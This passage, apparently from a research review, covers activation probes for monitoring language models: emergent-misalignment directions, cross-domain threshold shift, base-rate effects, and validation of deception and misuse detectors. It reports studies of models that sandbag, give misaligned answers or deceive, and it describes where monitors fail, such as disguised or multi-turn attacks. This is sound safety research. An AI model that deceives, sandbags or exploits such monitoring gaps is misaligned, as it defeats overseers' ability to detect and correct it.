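Further training can bring behaviours together as well as separate them. When developers fine-tune a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, it may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models fine-tuned on different data. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues also suppressed misaligned behaviour across models, as Haseeb and Tahir (2026) note in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*

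Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also share the components that produce the behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed activations along that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. The researchers then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original Qwen model:

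| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The drop shows that these heads matter to the behaviour, at least on the nine prompts tested. The overlap between models is less surprising because all three started from the same model and were trained on advice, and the researchers found all three directions using the same pairs of answers, which the medical model had written.

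Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data and found much less agreement:

| Model | Data behind the two directions | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
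| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The "unpopular tastes" data contain replies that do little or no harm, such as expressing a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Yet the direction from these data was closer to the direction for bad medical advice than was the direction from the same medical advice written as code. Changing the format also cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average, so some of the low cosines may come from weaker and noisier directions.

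Li and colleagues removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3%. Noise is a poor explanation for these opposite effects. The convergence that Soligo and colleagues found therefore seems to hold for models trained on similar kinds of conversation, not for misalignment in general.

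Fine-tuning may join properties that the model already represents as similar. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on the broader test questions.

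By contrast, post-training moved the direction for sycophancy further from those for other falsehoods, while the direction for plain facts hardly changed. Since post-training can move directions closer together or further apart, citing it explains little unless we can also predict which properties will move together. Similarity of prompts and format is the most promising predictor so far.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

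A property may also lack a single direction because it needs several dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might form a reducible feature because they can vary independently. Dog breeds might too, if each breed has its own direction in the model and only one is active at a time. The circle that represents the days of the week appears to be irreducible, and intervening on it changed models' answers to questions such as which day is two days after Monday.

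Transfer tests can be misleading for a circular feature such as the day of the week. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the direction from one day to the next turns by about 51 degrees with each step. The step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday therefore have a cosine of −0.90. A probe for "one day later" trained on the first step would give reversed results on the second, even though the model represents the whole week in one consistent way.

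There is little evidence that any safety property has an irreducible multi-dimensional representation, meaning one that can't be split into independent directions. Maskey and colleagues suggest that over-refusal might, because its activations spread over more dimensions than those for correct refusals. But several independent directions would produce the same spread, and Engels and colleagues would count those as reducible.

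Even the weekday circle may be less continuous than it looks. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early layer's activations around the circle at a constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Neither times of day nor uncertainty between two days filled the gaps between days, so the model seems to use seven separate states arranged in a circle.

### Telling the explanations apart

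Most of these explanations can hold together. Pretraining could create a shared truth direction because it helps prediction, and post-training could then move sycophancy away from it. A probe might still miss what remains because its labels mix several variables or its training set contains a shortcut. To find out how much each cause contributes, researchers would have to change one at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
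|---|---|---|
| Similar outputs | Train one copy of a model to refuse in the same words for every reason, and another to use different words for each | The refusal directions are further apart in the second copy |
| Mixed labels | Label the same replies separately for falsity, intent and the user's wishes | Probes for the separate variables transfer better |
| Storage relative to the task | Put the same true and false claims into several tasks, with matched wording | Probes still fail on tasks left out of training |
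| Shortcuts | Rewrite the training examples so that wording no longer predicts the label | Transfer improves without any examples from the new domain |
| Usefulness for prediction | Pretrain small models on text where truth in two subjects is either correlated or independent | The subjects share a direction only when truth is correlated |
| Post-training | Run the same tests on versions of a model saved before, during and after post-training | Directions join or separate during post-training |

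To compare any two explanations, researchers can make each change separately on the same kind of model and see which one affects transfer. Similar outputs and post-training are harder to separate because post-training usually teaches the outputs too, so the two copies in the first experiment should receive equal amounts of training on the same requests. Prediction and post-training are easier to separate because post-training can't have created a direction that already transfers in the base model.

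Mixed labels and shortcuts both add an unwanted variable to the probe. Rewriting the text removes a cue in the wording but does not change what the user wants, so only separate labels would isolate that variable. Separate labels would also let researchers tell whether a property splits because the labels were mixed or because the model stores it relative to the task. If a probe for falsity alone still needed a new direction in every task, mixed labels could not be the reason.

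Shortcuts and storage relative to the task are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both make a probe depend on something found only in its own domain. Training the probe on more varied data should eventually overcome shortcuts, but would help less if the model represented the property differently in each task. Steering offers another check, but Ying and colleagues measured effects for domain-specific directions that were too small to settle the question.

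## What this means for building monitors

Developers have to decide which replies a monitor should flag, even if they don't know why a property has the same direction in some domains and different directions in others. AUROC alone isn't enough to make this decision. Scores can shift between domains, so a threshold that works in one can fail in another. Deception may also be so rare that most flags are false even when the probe is good.

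### One threshold, several domains

Suppose that a probe's scores for honest and deceptive replies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that deceptive replies score 3 points higher on average in every domain. A developer sets the threshold at 2.33 using customer-service conversations, where it flags 1% of honest replies. In fiction, all scores are 1.5 points higher, and in computer code they are 1.5 points lower:

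| Domain | AUROC | Honest replies flagged | Deceptive replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Fiction | 0.98 | 20% | 99% |
| Code | 0.98 | Less than 0.01% | 20% |

The probe ranks replies equally well in every domain, but with this threshold it flags a fifth of the honest replies in fiction and misses four fifths of the lies in code. Differences between the domain averages $m_d$ are enough to cause these errors.

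In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts in probes that detect breaches of written rules, such as limits on keeping personal data. They trained a difference-of-means probe on Llama-3.2-1B for each of 20 regulatory domains and tested it on the others. The average AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains. But a threshold meant to flag 5% of compliant cases flagged a median of 7% in other domains, and at least 26% in the worst 5% of domain pairs. The probes may transfer so well because their directions represent wrongdoing in general. Deleting the rule from the text did not make them less accurate, so they can't have been comparing the case with the rule.

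Thresholds can fail even within one benchmark. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) set a threshold intended to keep false alarms to at most 10% on AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents. The probe then flagged 18.67% of the negative test examples. If the calibration and test examples had come from the same distribution, a false alarm rate this high would occur less than 0.2% of the time. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) similarly warns that the curated prompts developers use to set thresholds for jailbreak detectors can differ substantially from what real users write.

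### When deception is rare

Suppose that 10 of 100,000 replies are deceptive, and that a probe catches 90% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It produces 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. In general, if a share $p$ of replies is deceptive, the probe catches a share $r$ of them and it flags a share $f$ of honest replies, then the share of flags that are right is

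$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

This is already a very good probe. With normally distributed scores of equal spread, its AUROC would be 0.995. A higher threshold reduces the false flags, but it also misses more lies:

| Honest replies flagged | Deceptive replies caught, of 10 | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 7.0 | 100 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 10 | 31% |

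Al Zami and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 0.85 on unseen sets of lies. A probe with that AUROC would catch only about 2 of the 10 lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Whether 1,000 false flags are acceptable depends on what each one triggers. A monitor that interrupted 1,000 honest conversations to stop 9 lies would be hard to tolerate, but sending 1% of replies to a more careful check may require little extra work.

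### One probe trained on varied data

The simplest design is a single probe, and its success depends heavily on the training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. On new examples from the same sets, accuracy was above 98% for all seven models tested. But on Llama-3.1-70B, a probe trained with the ForbiddenQuestions set flagged only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, another standard set, and 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. Changing the threshold would probably not have fixed this, because a uniform shift in scores would not normally make a probe flag harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

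A text classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original sets, so the probes could do well on the training task without detecting harm. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts with alarming words in XSTest. These failures are a good argument against narrow training but not against probes in general, because Fomin's probes, which were trained on many more datasets, still did well on datasets left out of training.

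Varying the training data also has limits. Sadhu and colleagues pooled examples from 11 sources, covering regulatory compliance, professional questions and harmful content, and trained probes on all but one source at a time. On the unseen source, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.728, as did a text classifier. Probes trained on that source averaged 0.849. When they left out a whole family of sources, either safety or compliance, transfer to the missing family fell to about chance. Adding more sources from one family may therefore do little to improve performance on another.

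The strongest case for broad training comes from a probe that the AI company Reflection AI built for its model Beam, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The team trained it on about a million labelled passages from more than 52,000 conversations to detect both requests for help with cyberattacks and the model's assistance with them. The probe is a small recurrent network rather than a linear probe. It has about 350,000 parameters and carries information forward from earlier tokens.

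The researchers set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On the test set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. The probe was still improving at the largest amount of training data. Yet with the same threshold, its false alarms varied widely between sources:

| Source of conversations | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
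|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan, a data vendor | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| SWE-chat, coding sessions used only for testing | None included | 0.6% |

The Gray Swan false-alarm rate is uncertain, with a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. Even so, the table suggests that broad training doesn't remove threshold shift, since the first four sources all contributed training data. On short requests from another external benchmark, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones.

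Probes trained with one label per conversation were slightly better than probes trained on labelled passages at recognising that a conversation contained harm, but much worse at finding the harmful passage. A monitor that has to stop a model partway through a task therefore needs to be trained on labelled passages.

### Which shifts broke Google's probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied the same kind of misuse on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request might sit among entire code repositories. The designs differed mainly in how they combined the scores of individual tokens:

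| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, one for each of 20 detectors | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

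A harmful 50-token request makes up only 0.005% of a million-token prompt, so it barely changes a plain average of the probe's token scores. Using the highest single-token score risks false alarms, because any of the million tokens in a harmless prompt might score high. Averaging the scores over ten tokens at a time and then taking the highest average worked well on both problems. The probe that used this method was trained without long prompts, so the plain average probably failed because of how it combined token scores, not because Gemini represented harm differently in long prompts.

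Training directly on long prompts also worked but made training 22 times as expensive. Other shifts remained difficult. The ten-token design, which the researchers selected for further tests, missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of requests that a language model had rewritten to disguise them. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

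The choice of probe design affected error much more than luck in training. In a typical training run, the best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the plain linear average. Picking the best of 100 runs typically lowered the error by only another 0.3 percentage points. Google has since used the findings to deploy misuse probes in Gemini.

### Whose text to train on

Developers often have to train a probe on text that the monitored model did not write, because the model rarely produces examples of misbehaviour when they need them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that post-trained models recognise their own output, and that the entropy of their next-token predictions, a measure of uncertainty, is three to four times lower on it than on other text. Text the model did not write may therefore act as a separate domain, which is a reason for caution about probes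 trained on it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tried this approach. It prompted Llama-3.1-8B to underperform on mathematics problems, trained probes on the transcripts and applied them to other models that were sandbagging. The probes failed on one of these models, Oak. The failure can't be attributed to the source of the text alone, because Llama-3.1-8B was also weaker than the models under test, so even its honest attempts could look like underperformance.

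Alfano and colleagues also included conversations written by other models, and their probe worked well. The difference may come from the property being detected. Instructions for an attack are harmful whoever wrote them, whereas an answer is sandbagging only if the model that wrote it could have done better. We should expect text from other models to be safer for training misuse probes than deception probes.

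### Probes matched to threats, and routers

A developer who is worried about a particular kind of lie can train a probe for it. Natarajan and colleagues got better results by matching the training instructions to the kind of lie, but labelled examples of the target behaviour help far more. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, though some of that success may come from each dataset's wording. Labelled examples are rarely available for the most worrying lies.

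Running many matched probes together also adds up their false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest replies independently, at least one of them will flag

$$1-0.99^{16}\approx 15\%$$

of honest replies. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06%, and it would miss more lies as a result. Real probes overlap, so the total would be lower than 15%, but a developer still has to set the thresholds for the whole group.

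A router would avoid this by choosing one probe for each reply. Natarajan and colleagues did not build a router, but they did pick the best deception-type probe for each dataset after seeing the results. This gave a mean AUROC of 0.797, which is roughly the most a router could score by choosing among these probes by dataset. The best single probe scored 0.721, and the standard probe scored 0.689. If a router's wrong choices did as well as the standard probe, it would need to pick the best probe for about 30% of datasets, on average, to match the best single probe. Wrong choices could easily do worse than the standard probe, which would raise this figure.

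Routing by task should be easier than routing by kind of lie. Activations make the task easy to identify, but telling concealment from an honest refusal would require a good deal of information about the reply. Correctness probes are therefore the most promising use of routing, since trivia and word problems seem to need different directions. A router could also use the same probe everywhere and change only the threshold, which would suit the regulatory domains that Sadhu and colleagues studied. Either way, it needs a fallback for replies that don't resemble any of its known domains.

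### Giving the probe less to learn from

Another approach is to restrict what the probe can read, so that it has fewer chances to learn a shortcut. Yoo and Skapars selected components of the activations, Srey and colleagues used compressed features, and transfer improved in both cases.

Sparse autoencoders offer a similar restriction. *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect personal data for the online retailer Rakuten. Probes on sparse autoencoder features transferred better from synthetic examples to real production data than the other approaches Goodfire tried. Goodfire acknowledges that researchers still dispute how useful these features are for such tasks. Personal data may also be easier to recognise across domains than deception.

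*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also found that probes on these features outperformed probes on raw activations when extra computation was not available. When it is available, the paper recommends prompting the model with the monitoring task and then probing its activations, a method that generalised well from few examples. Cooney and colleagues' probe, built around the question "did you lie in the last message?", works similarly. However, the model has to process extra text for every check, so this method saves less computation than an ordinary probe.

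### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A probe that is too imprecise to trigger an intervention can still select replies for a monitor that uses more compute. In the rarity example, the probe flags 9 of the 10 lies and about 1,000 honest replies. If a language model then checks the flagged replies, catching 90% of the lies and wrongly flagging 1% of the honest replies, about 8 true flags and 10 false ones remain. The language model has to process only 1% of the traffic. A real system would probably do worse, because the honest replies that the probe flags are those that most resemble lies. The language model also never checks the lie that the probe missed.

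Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Their system accepted prompts below the lower threshold, flagged those above the higher one and sent the rest to a language model. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges of most settings overlapped. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* also found that a probe and a language model together did better than either alone. Its probe mistakenly rated "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, an error that a language model should be able to correct.

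Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra compute. Its later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens exchanges with a linear probe, then uses a probe and an external classifier together to check the exchanges that the first stage flags. According to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, the first stage sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a related cascade with lightweight classifiers in the first stage refused 0.036% of production traffic. Two stages can therefore reduce interventions to a level that would be hard to reach with a single probe.

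These systems look for harmful requests and answers, which another model can recognise by reading them. Deception may leave no such evidence, which makes a probe most useful there but also hardest for a second model to check. If a model falsely says "I do not know", a second model that reads only those words cannot tell whether the probe was right to flag them. It would need some other check, such as asking the first model the same question in a different setting. Engels, who worked on the Gemini probes, thinks a language model is usually the better classifier, but lists deception among the exceptions where a probe may have an advantage.

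### Targeted or broad

Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to define the threats they face and match probes to them, while the results for Beam suggest that more varied data keeps improving a single probe. These positions are largely compatible, because the probes for Gemini and Beam each target one threat, cyber misuse, and their training is broad only within that threat. Neither result suggests that one probe could detect misuse, deception and reasoning errors together.

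Broad training works for misuse partly because labels are easy to produce in bulk. A language model labelled all the training passages for the Beam probe by answering a fixed series of questions about the company's policy. Nobody can label strategic deception this way with much confidence, because the label depends on what the model believes and intends. The lies in a large staged collection may also share signs of being staged, and a probe could learn to detect those signs instead of deception. Results for deception are mixed so far. Al Zami and colleagues found that adding more sets of lies improved performance on unseen sets, but Cooney and colleagues found that varying the instructions did not help.

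For deception, it therefore makes sense to start with a broad probe and add a matched probe for each kind of lie the broad one is known to miss, such as false claims of ignorance. A single probe is reasonable for refusal across languages, and for the truth of plain statements if its training data include negations.

### A validation procedure

A developer should first write down what counts as a positive case and list the domains where the monitor will run, including ordinary traffic where almost nothing is wrong. The labels should follow that definition, so if the monitor is meant to detect intent to deceive, honest mistakes and openly requested fiction should be labeled as negatives.

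The main test is to hold out whole domains, one at a time, and remove near-copies of the held-out data from the training set. The results of Sadhu and colleagues suggest holding out entire families as well. The developer should publish the score for every held-out domain, not only the average.

Each probe's score needs to be compared with the score a classifier can get from wording alone. If the developer searched for the best layer, the score also needs to be compared with that of random directions given the same search. Sadhu and colleagues found that a random direction reached an average AUROC of 0.71 on their data after they chose the best of 17 layers for it. A probe that scored 0.75 after the same search would be only 0.04 above that average.

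The developer should then choose the layer, the tokens, the way of combining them and the threshold before looking at the test data. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on validation data that used non-coding prompts as ordinary traffic, then tested them on data that used coding prompts instead. This gives a more realistic estimate of how well a threshold will hold up than drawing both sets from the same source.

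Low false-alarm rates require many harmless examples. Suppose that the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $n$ independent harmless examples. The chance that the true false-alarm rate still exceeds $f$ is $(1-f)^n$, so 95% confidence requires

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
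| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These are minimum numbers, and they hold only if the examples come from the same distribution as the traffic. Variations on one template are not independent examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless templates for one of its datasets, too few to guarantee even a 10% rate.

After fixing the threshold, the developer can report the share of lies the monitor catches and the share of honest replies it flags in each held-out domain, then calculate how many flags would be correct at several plausible rates of deception. The next step is to run the monitor on real traffic without letting it intervene, as Anthropic did with its cascade. This shows how many replies the monitor would flag, but not how many lies it misses.

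Finally, the developer has to recheck the threshold whenever the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that a probe's rankings can survive an update while its threshold drifts, although updates to a post-trained model cause less drift than updates to a base model. The paper describes a remedy from computer security, in which the developer scores fresh harmless examples at each release and resets the threshold to keep the intended false-alarm rate.
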